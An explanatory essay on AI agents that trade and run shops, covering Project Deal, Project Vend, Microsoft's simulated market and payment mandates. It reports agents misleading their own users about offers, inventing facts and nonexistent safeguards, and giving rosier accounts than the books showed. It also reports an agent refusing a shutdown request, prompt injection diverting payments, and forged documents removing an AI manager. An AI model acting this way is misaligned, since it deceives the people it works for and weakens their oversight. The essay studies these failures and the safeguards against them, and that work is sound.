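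The exchanges' power to cancel bad trades afterwards also gave firms a reason to stop buying during the crash, when buyers were most needed. If a firm bought a share at $10 and resold it at $38, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share it didn't have. Firms told the regulators' staff that they had considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading.

### Disputes over the cause

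Early theories included a typing error, hackers and terrorists, but Compliance Week reported that the preliminary investigation had found no evidence for any of them. In *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press column, Daly blames one badly timed sale made with an unsophisticated program. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) argues that there was "no one culprit", because markets were jumpy and sellers were struggling to find buyers before the big order arrived.

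The figures mostly support Chilton. By 2:45, the mutual fund had sold 35,000 contracts, less than half of the more than 80,000 net sales by all longer-term sellers. Its program then sold even more contracts during the recovery, so its selling alone can't explain the crash. But the order seems to have pushed sales above what longer-term buyers took, which was about 50,000 contracts. Without the fund's 35,000, net sales would have been only about 45,000, assuming nobody else behaved differently.

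In April 2015 the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, against the trader Navinder Singh Sarao. Encyclopedia.pub reports that the charges included spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. Prosecutors said he had placed orders for thousands of E-Minis just before the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. He admitted deceiving other traders, but his plea does not establish how much of the fall he caused. The charges came nearly five years after the crash, even though the exchange recorded each trade's time and the accounts on both sides.

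### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The crash shows that programs can cause serious harm together even when each one follows its instructions. If Waddell & Reed had tested its program in a calm market, the firm would have seen results like those in the table's middle column and found nothing wrong. A firm that tests its buying agent alone could miss a problem in the same way.

A similar loop could arise in procurement. Suppose 100 manufacturers each need one order of bearings, and their agents each ask 300 suppliers for a quote. The suppliers' agents receive 30,000 enquiries about 100 orders. If they treat enquiries as a sign of demand, they may raise prices, and buying agents may respond by ordering before prices rise further. This is speculation, but the loop would require only the selling program's mistake of treating activity as demand.

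AI agents could also stop buying simultaneously, as buyers did in the flash crash. Many firms might tell their agents to stop and ask a person whenever prices look strange. If prices looked strange everywhere at once, all of those agents would stop together, and the people they asked would face more cases than they could read.

The flash crash is a less apt comparison for speed. Two agents that negotiate in words need seconds or minutes to reach a deal, and the bearings take days to arrive, so a manufacturer has some time to cancel. That time helps only if somebody looks at the deal before the goods ship.

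Language-model agents also differ from the programs of 2010 in what they can take into account. An agent with orders to sell $4.1 billion of futures might notice that the price was collapsing and ask whether to continue, even if nobody had told it to watch the price. But an analyst can calculate from the 9% rule how many resales would make the selling grow uncontrollably, and nobody can do that calculation for an agent whose next move depends on how it interprets a message.

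Circuit breakers are the hardest safeguard to transfer from stock exchanges to deals between AI agents. A marketplace that hosts all of its agents' deals resembles an exchange, and researchers have proposed circuit breakers for such marketplaces. But when firms' agents deal with each other directly, nobody has the authority to halt both sides. Each firm can stop only its own agent, as the share-trading firms did at 2:45. There may also be no price movement to trigger a halt, for example when an agent sends a production forecast to a supplier.

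Cancelling trades has the same difficulty. The exchanges could identify 20,000 bad trades in an evening because they could compare each one with the price of identical shares at 2:40, minutes earlier. A twelve-month contract for bearings has no such price for comparison. Even if the supplier agrees to cancel the contract, it has already read the forecast.

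## Project Deal: a market in which agents traded without asking their owners

Nobody can calculate in advance what language-model agents will agree to, so the practical way to find out is to give them money to spend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for a week in December 2025. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market for the company's San Francisco office. Claude agents wrote every listing, made every offer and closed every sale, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

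### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each had a budget of $100. The company paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus their earnings from sales and minus their spending. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers shaped the agent's standing instructions.

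The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked agents at random, one at a time, and the chosen agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. No agent asked its owner a question or sought approval during the trading. The employees had made their decisions in the interview. They could watch some of the trading but could not stop a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Goods would change hands in only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one. Nobody learned which market it was until after a survey.

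The random assignment of models is the most useful part of the design. Many employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings, price limits and instructions in both. If people consistently did better with Opus, the model is the likely reason.

### What the stronger model was worth

Agents can evidently run a small market without help. In the real market, they made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

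| Outcome | Estimated difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. By the usual threshold of 0.05, chance is unlikely to explain the extra deals and the better prices, but it could explain the other differences. The price estimates use all 782 sales in the four markets and compare sales of the same item, but they are still imprecise. Their p-values imply 95% ranges of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers.

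These sums are large for a market where the median price was $12. The average participant in the real market sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, so at the estimated rates a person represented by Haiku would have lost about $14 of a $100 budget, not counting missed deals. Anthropic cautions that the sales were not random, so the estimates may be too high if Opus agents picked out better opportunities.

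One participant was selling a lab-grown ruby. The Opus agent asked $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. The Haiku agent asked $40, and a buyer bargained the price down to $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

Haiku buyers facing Opus sellers may have been in the worst position. Those sales averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Haiku sellers averaged $19.69 from Haiku buyers and $18.84 from Opus buyers, according to the blogger dgallitelli's summary of the experiment's technical appendix. On these figures, buying with Haiku instead of Opus cost the owner a lot only when the seller had Opus. But the averages cover different goods, which may explain some of the gap.

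### Why satisfaction is a poor alarm

Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 when Opus had represented them and 4.06 when Haiku had. Survey respondents also saw their results from all four markets and ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 respondents who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

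People may still be able to tell the difference, because the survey was too small to rule that out. With 28 people, a split has to reach 20 to 8 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If 61% of all users preferred their Opus result, a survey of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The satisfaction scores are also compatible with a modest preference for Opus.

But the participants could compare what different agents had done with the same belongings, which ordinary users will not be able to do. The owner of the ruby would normally see a sale at $35, which looks reasonable for something lying in a drawer, and would never learn about the $65. Likewise, the bearings manufacturer can see its 4% discount but not the 7% that a better agent might have negotiated.

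This loss of control leaves nothing odd in the records. Every price could fall within the owner's limits, so a policing agent that enforced spending caps would have no reason to step in. Customers would say in a survey that they were reasonably content. Dgallitelli concludes that somebody has to audit the outcomes and compare them across models. Anthropic found the gap by having different models trade the same goods. A large firm could do something similar by giving two models the same batch of past orders to negotiate with simulated suppliers. Someone who sells three things a year can't, because a difference of a few dollars is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between sales.

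### Prices steered the agents more than manners did

About 41% of participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, according to dgallitelli. One asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to colleagues. Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold. Buyers who gave such instructions paid an estimated $0.56 more than other buyers, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.778).

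Sellers who asked their agents to negotiate aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to $0.95 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.275). The asking price a seller named therefore seems to have influenced the result more than the negotiating style they requested.

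The agents did act on instructions about their manner. An employee named Rowan asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent played that part while haggling over the folding bike, even holding its hat to its chest. It paid $65 after the seller had suggested $75, but the style had no obvious effect on the bargain.

This finding is weaker than the one about models. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed in other ways, and sellers who asked for more may have owned better things. Anthropic also cites work by Imas, Lee and Misra that found prompting does affect how well agents perform. Still, a firm that wants to steer its buying agent would do better to write "no more than $4.10 per bearing, no commitment beyond three months" than "drive a hard bargain", because it can check afterwards whether the agent kept to those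 limits.

### The second snowboard

When the participants met to exchange their goods, one of them collected a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had worked out his taste exactly from a short interview, but he didn't need a second snowboard.

A supervisory agent that checked the purchase against his stated preferences or his budget would have approved it. Catching the mistake required asking him or having a list of what he owned. A firm could make the same mistake on a larger scale if its buying agent ordered 5,000 bearings of the right type while a full pallet of them sat in the warehouse.

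Asking owners to approve each deal would have taken little time. If both owners had approved each of the 186 deals, they would have given 372 approvals in total, or between five and six per person. At two minutes each, everyone would have spent about 11 minutes over the week. This market did not have the volume that makes human approval so burdensome for a firm with 200 agents. Anthropic left people out to see what would happen, and wrote in a footnote that the design "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world."

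Agents also made things up in their owners' names. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply, claiming it had been moving into a new place and now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that Claude was acting like a human online. The outing went ahead without harm, but a buying agent that invented a fact about a manufacturer's plans could mislead a supplier into a contract.

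### How far one office's results carry

The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to test the company's models. They traded with colleagues, used money they had been given, and mostly got rid of things they no longer wanted, so they had little reason to cheat. They also may not have cared much about $3, which would help explain the flat satisfaction scores. Anthropic staff analysed the results, and dgallitelli notes that they did not register their analysis plan in advance and have not released the data.

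Other research supports the finding that the choice of model affects the outcome. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that dgallitelli cites, found that with weaker agents, buyers paid about 2% more and sellers lost up to 14% of their profit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over supply contracts, with 540 negotiations in each version of the experiment. Less capable models more often accepted contracts that lost money, and the wording of the instructions did not explain this.

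Newer models still differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated online business for a year and scores how much of each bargaining range they keep. Accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50. The best of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.596. Results varied about four times as much between models as between the six types of supplier, so the business owner's choice of model mattered more than the type of supplier.

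### Microsoft's simulated market

Project Deal couldn't measure how close its agents came to the best possible result, because nobody knew what a used snowboard was worth to each buyer. A simulation can measure this, and *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one.

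Each customer wants certain items and amenities. A purchase that includes all of them is worth twice the average price of the items, and one that lacks even one is worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. Buying it for $10 at such a restaurant leaves the customer $12 better off, because the meal is worth $22. Buying it for $8 at a restaurant without outdoor seating leaves the customer $8 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses for all customers, and the researchers compared it with the highest total possible.

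Some models came close to that maximum when the agents started with the three best-matching businesses. Even when the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. This is good evidence for the economists' view that agents can find out things customers would not have time to ask about.

But more choice made the results worse. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents didn't contact many more businesses when they had more to choose from, even though agents are supposed to let a manufacturer ask three hundred suppliers instead of three. Gemini 2.5 Flash did contact them all, but its results also got worse.

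Bansal and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because agents tended to accept early offers. Agents took the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never took the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but with a longer list of businesses, the first reply is more likely to come from an unsuitable one. Suppliers would also learn to answer quickly instead of offering a better deal. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the samples seem to be small. Those in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post, such as 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model.

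The simulation also included dishonest sellers, which Project Deal lacked. Some businesses claimed fake awards or made up cases of food poisoning at their rivals. Others used prompt injection, planting text that an agent may mistake for an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. A choice of model that looked unimportant in an honest market could therefore send all of a customer's payments to a dishonest seller.

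These models date from 2025, and later work has tried to measure and fix the weakness. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, first checks whether the order of the options affects a model's choice, since an agent that always picks the first option has no preferences to measure. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) found that leading models usually complete a negotiation but often accept a poor deal. Explicitly telling them to act in the user's interest helped, but not enough. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), also from Microsoft, therefore proposes training agents to disclose information selectively, hold to a limit and walk away from a bad offer.

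An agent that reveals the lowest price its owner will accept has little left to bargain with. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) starts from Project Deal and examines what negotiating agents should tell each other. One option is to give both sides' exact preferences to a mediator, which works out an agreement without passing them on. The supplier would then not see the manufacturer's forecast, though the mediator would hold it.

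### What changes when the owner stays involved

Microsoft's researchers recommend that agents assist people instead of replacing them in important transactions. Neither Project Deal nor Magentic Marketplace tested this, since both left people out. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations with and without a user, across seven bargaining games and eight models. The user, played by another language model, briefed the agent at the start, answered questions along the way and had to consent to the final deal.

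Agents with an involved user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user briefed the agent properly but then replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you". There was no gain (−0.3%) when the user replied that way from the start. A person who has stopped paying attention and approves whatever appears on the screen resembles the last kind of user.

The gain was largest in games about a single price or sum of money, where each extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. There was no gain in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. Only one side had a user in these negotiations, so the advantage might shrink if both did. On the other hand, agents without a user received a complete description of what the user wanted, and the snowboard buyer's agent had nothing as complete. Asking a real owner might therefore help more than asking the user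 did in these games.

Pan and colleagues also found that agents committed misconduct towards the other side, such as inventing rival buyers, about twice as often when a user was present. In 14.3% of games, they also misled or pressured their own user. One agent told its user that a $48 offer was $52. The misconduct persisted even when the user sent only stock phrases. The user could not see the agents' conversation, and so had to rely on the agent's account when deciding whether to consent to a deal. For approval to be meaningful, an owner therefore needs to see the other side's actual offer, not just the agent's summary.

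## Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper with an AI manager

The agents in Project Deal had no supervisor. In another experiment at the same San Francisco office, Anthropic had two agents run a shop, with one managing the other. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the manager ruled on hundreds of requests for leniency toward customers, and why the company doubts that having a manager helped.

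In phase one, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop alone from a small refrigerator and some baskets. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, and the shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking their cost, then sold them at a loss. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. When one of them pointed out that nearly every customer qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. On April 1 it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to poor tools and to the model's training as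 a helpful assistant. It also warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

### Seymour Cash

For phase two, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. They also opened branches in New York and London. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.

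The manager was a third agent, Seymour Cash. It set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it on a Slack channel for agents. In one message, Seymour Cash gave two rules: "All financial decisions require CEO approval" and "No pricing under 50% margin." Under the second rule, an item that cost the shop $2 had to sell for at least $4. Seymour Cash could refuse a request, which made it a policing agent.

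It wasn't especially careful. The same message put sales so far at $2,649.20 and the target at $15,000, but gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

Claudius could find a supplier and choose a product, but Anthropic gave it no means of payment, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. The agents had much more freedom over what they charged customers and what they gave away.

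### One refusal in nine

After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, a refusal rate of about 11%.

A purchasing manager can approve nearly every request and still be doing the job well, because the staff may be sensible or may stop making foolish requests once they know a manager will look at them. Judging Seymour Cash would require knowing how many of the 800 or more approved requests were bad for the shop, and Anthropic does not give that number.

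The figures for other concessions suggest that many were, since refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discounted item still brings in part of its price, but Anthropic notes that refunds and credits gave up all the revenue. Seymour Cash's margin rule covered prices, which refunds don't change, so the agents could be as generous as before without breaking it. Refunds still needed approval, but it was easy to get.

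Anthropic published only the changes, so the total cost of this generosity is unknown. The invented figures below show how the total could have risen.

| Concession | Cost of each | Number before | Number after | Total cost before | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | $3 | 100 | 20 | $300 | $60 |
| Free item | $10 | 20 | 10 | $200 | $100 |
| Refund | $15 | 10 | 30 | $150 | $450 |
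| Store credit | $10 | 20 | 40 | $200 | $400 |
| All | | 150 | 100 | $850 | $1,010 |

In this example the shop makes a third fewer concessions but spends 19% more on them. If it had started with two refunds and four credits, the same percentage changes would have cut the total from $570 to $330. A firm that judged its supervisor by the number of discounts would conclude in both cases that the supervisor had done well.

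Anthropic's chart shows the shop making heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Besides the manager, Claudius had newer models, better tools and firmer instructions, and employees had grown tired of pressing it for deals. Anthropic suspects the profit came in spite of the manager.

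### Two agents with the same blind spots

According to Anthropic, Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. This is correlated error, in which a supervisor tends to make mistakes in the same situations as the agent it supervises.

Shared blind spots can make a supervisor much less effective. Suppose a worker gets 100 out of 1,000 decisions wrong. A supervisor that misses 10% of those errors lets 10 through. If it shares the worker's blind spots and misses 80%, it lets 80 through and catches only a fifth of the errors. Adding a second supervisor of the same kind would not help much. If it also missed 80% of the errors that reached it, 64 would remain.

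A firm could easily mistake a supervisor that misses most of its buying agent's errors for one that catches them. Suppose the bearings manufacturer tests its supervisor with errors its staff invented, such as a misplaced decimal point or a blacklisted supplier. The supervisor might catch 90% of these and still miss most of the errors the buying agent actually makes. A better test would use past mistakes by the buying agent that people had already identified.

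Anthropic never tried a manager that ran on a different model, so its diagnosis is plausible but untested. Other models may share the weakness. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI and related companies, whose agents had used six language models in total. Andon Labs found all of its agents very sycophantic, meaning they went to great lengths to please customers, often at the expense of the business. If that comes from training chatbots to be helpful, as Anthropic also suspects, a manager from another developer might have approved many of the same refunds, because changing the model helps only where the two models have different weaknesses.

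A supervisor also needs information that the worker doesn't have. Andon Labs reproduces an exchange from a deployment with two operating agents and a CEO agent. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, one of the operating agents told the CEO agent that the idea could bring in "$500+ monthly recurring with zero risk", though it was only beginning its research. The CEO agent repeated the figure and the claim of zero risk, and called the plan an "empire transformation". It had checked nothing, so its approval rested only on the operating agent's guess.

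Long conversations between agents made this worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually brought Seymour Cash's rambling under control with more forceful instructions. In Andon Labs' deployment, people handled refunds by hand. Once, when they were slow to respond, the CEO agent described the delay as a nuclear payment apocalypse and created a pile of useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that in extreme cases such escalation stopped agents from using their tools efficiently.

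Over months of operation, Andon Labs saw no operating agent try to overrule or get around a decision by the CEO agent. The agents still gave away the shop's money, so an owner who checked only for disobedience would have found nothing wrong.

### Four hundred pounds of onions

Both agents missed the same problem with one contract. A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius whether it would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically. It looked up wholesale prices, which ranged from $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and drafted terms for 400 pounds at the midpoint of $0.65, or $260 in total.

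Under these terms, the engineer would have bought the onions directly in January, without the shop handling them, and the two sides would have settled the difference between $0.65 and the market price. If the market price was $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60, and if it was $0.50, the engineer would have owed the shop the same amount. The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without earning a fee.

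The plan was also illegal, because the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States. After another employee pointed this out, Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

The approval rule had worked as written. Claudius took a financial decision to its manager, and the manager approved it. A spending cap would probably not have stopped a $260 contract either. One colleague stopped it after happening to read the channel and recognize a conflict with an obscure law, but a firm can't count on that. Few human shopkeepers would have known the law, but many would have asked why a snack shop was speculating on vegetables.

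Having a manager may also make a worker less careful. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed down and added that the job "would need CEO approval anyway", though Seymour Cash's record as CEO suggests that this was a weak safeguard.

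### How forged papers removed the manager

After Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking the shopkeeper, the company let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reports that the newspaper's Claudius began with $1,000. At first a person approved its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval. Twelve orders of that size would have used nearly all of the $1,000.

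Claudius resisted at first and swore it would never order a PlayStation 5. Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, sent about 140 messages and persuaded it to give everything away for two hours. A colleague convinced it that charging for goods was against the newspaper's policy, and prices dropped to zero. Claudius later ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so somebody presumably approved that order, but Wilkins does not explain how it went through.

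Seymour Cash, the AI manager, then stopped the free promotion and said it would wait for sales to come in. Long replied with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour Cash's authority and halted all for-profit sales. Seymour Cash resisted somewhat, then accepted the suspension, and Claudius made everything free again. The newspaper ended the test after three weeks, with the shop about $1,000 in debt.

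Seymour Cash had recognised and corrected Claudius's mistake, so correlated error doesn't fully explain this failure. The problem was that anyone who could send Seymour Cash a document could remove it from its post. Something similar had happened at Anthropic, where an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the CEO agent. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member, Mihir, was the real CEO, and the people running the experiment had to put Seymour Cash back in charge.

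A more sceptical model would help. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested a newer Andon Labs agent called Vendo. One tried to make a request look official with a fake letter on hotel letterhead that cited senior Fortune staff, but Vendo refused the request. This is only one refusal in a different setting, and Vendo may have refused because of the request itself, without detecting the forgery.

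Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. It was right to refuse if the journalist had no authority over it, but refusing its operator in the same way would have been a serious loss of control. An agent that judges authority only by reading messages will sometimes obey an impostor or ignore its owner. It is safer to put the manager's powers and the off switch in ordinary software that only named people can change, whatever the agent believes.

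### What the human check caught

Requiring people to make the purchases stopped at least one fraud. Andon Labs reports that someone duplicated the Slack profile of one of its employees and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to place it. Human reviewers also blocked an email to MIT in which an agent offered to license algorithms on behalf of a customer who had pretended to have $1 million.

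But a check on purchases doesn't cover promises the agent makes to customers. One agent held a "happy hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including $50 of store credit. A customer asked for a thousand of these credits, and the agent agreed to issue $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000, but no money had left the account, so there was no purchase for anyone to refuse. Later the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the happy-hour orders. These customers had been playing a game at work and could accept the cancellation more easily than a supplier with a signed contract could.

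Two agents also described safeguards that did not exist, so an auditor who interviewed them instead of inspecting their software would have been falsely reassured. When an Andon Labs founder asked one agent who made sure that prices were fair, it invented a pricing team with a compliance officer, claimed that at least two members reviewed every change, and gave four names when asked. Another agent described in detail a nonexistent tool that filled an Amazon basket and paused for a person to click "Place Your Order".

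Andon Labs' staff could read almost every conversation with customers, but not everything the agents wrote to themselves and each other, so the company also used separate oversight agents to look for obvious misbehaviour in real time. To save money, these agents saw only short, overlapping stretches of messages, so they often couldn't tell whether a claim was true. For example, an oversight agent can't check the claim "your order has shipped" without the order records. Andon Labs also had a reasoning model periodically review much longer stretches of the history. The company's report doesn't give figures for the problems either system caught or missed, or for false alarms.

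### Procedures, costs and separate jobs

Anthropic rates fixed procedures among the most useful changes in phase two. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The inventory system also helped, because Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering, which made it harder for a customer to request something expensive and never pay.

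These measures probably worked better than the manager because they brought in facts from outside the model, such as the supplier's price, which doesn't change when Claudius tries to please a customer. Seymour Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model. A firm could go further and have ordinary software reject any sale below cost, which requires no judgement.

Separate roles also seem to have helped. Clothius handled the merchandise while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Branded stress balls sold best and earned a margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder, although the shop's own branded hats sold at a loss of about 50%. Clothius had its own tools and tasks, whereas Seymour Cash had the same customers, requests and habits as the agent it supervised.

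Anthropic kept adjusting the shop throughout, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. For example, some of the tungsten cubes became profitable when Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and could put logos on them in-house. That improvement is not evidence of whether supervision helped.

### Andon Market: an agent with a payment card

In 2026 Andon Labs removed the safeguard that had stopped the $5 MacBooks. It gave $100,000, a company card and internet access to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 10.

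Luna soon made some odd purchases. It ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale in the shop, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article in Spider's Web that draws on the New York Times. The quantity was arguably defensible, since two employees who each used two a day would need 250 days to get through them. An employee said that Luna also constantly ordered candles, in every size and scent. A budget check would have allowed both purchases, as it would have allowed the second snowboard in Project Deal.

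Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

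Employees in both businesses noticed these mistakes. They knew the kitchen and the stockroom, so they had the outside information that Seymour Cash lacked. But they worked under the agent and saw the goods only after it had ordered them, so they could only return, sell or display them. A barista who saw each order before payment could have stopped the egg order in a few seconds.

People caught some staffing errors in time to correct them. Luna scheduled too few workers for the busy weekend hours and changed the plan after talking to the team, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Other scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days, Spider's Web reports.

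In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it, so Andon Labs had to tell it to search its memory for the policy and judge the worker by it. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The worker had also charged snacks to the shop's credit card, according to an SFGate report cited in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

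Accounts differ on how much these businesses run themselves. Petersson describes them as having no human decision-makers, and Lichtenberg quotes him as doubting that humans could run the original vending machine much better. SFGate's reporter found that people at Andon Market still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. A clerk named Felix told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room, because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

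Luna's own reports have been rosier than the accounts. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice 13 days into the project, revenue was growing and the shop had started a book club. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported a loss so far of roughly $13,000, according to bzh.life. Revenue can grow while a shop loses money, but an owner who read only the post would have had the wrong impression. Luna also predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and the shop did not make a profit in that time.

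By September 2026 the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to the SFGate report. Revenue was far below even the cost of running the AI model. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, because five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock and for staff paid $22 to $24 an hour. Somebody else may be covering part of those costs.

The Stockholm café had taken in more than $5,700 by early May but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Andon Labs has since opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its shops, so that other firms can let agents run a business with access to email, phones and a bank account.

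## Signed payment mandates and spending limits

Luna, the agent at Andon Market, bought its candles and toilet seat covers with a company card. The bank can see from a card payment how much the buyer spent and where, but not what the agent's owner had asked for. Banks face this problem with consumers' agents too, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate is meant to supply the missing information. The user sets limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted shops, and software checks each purchase against them before any money moves. People still decide, but they set the limits instead of approving each deal.

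Google announced its version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Google said more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. That figure doesn't measure how many purchases were made using AP2. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to the payments vendor Eco. Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

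### One purchase, from instruction to receipt

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses a pair of sneakers as its example. The user wants one pair of a limited-edition model in a women's size 9, from one named shop, for no more than $200. She will not be there when the agent buys them. Combined with the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase goes like this:

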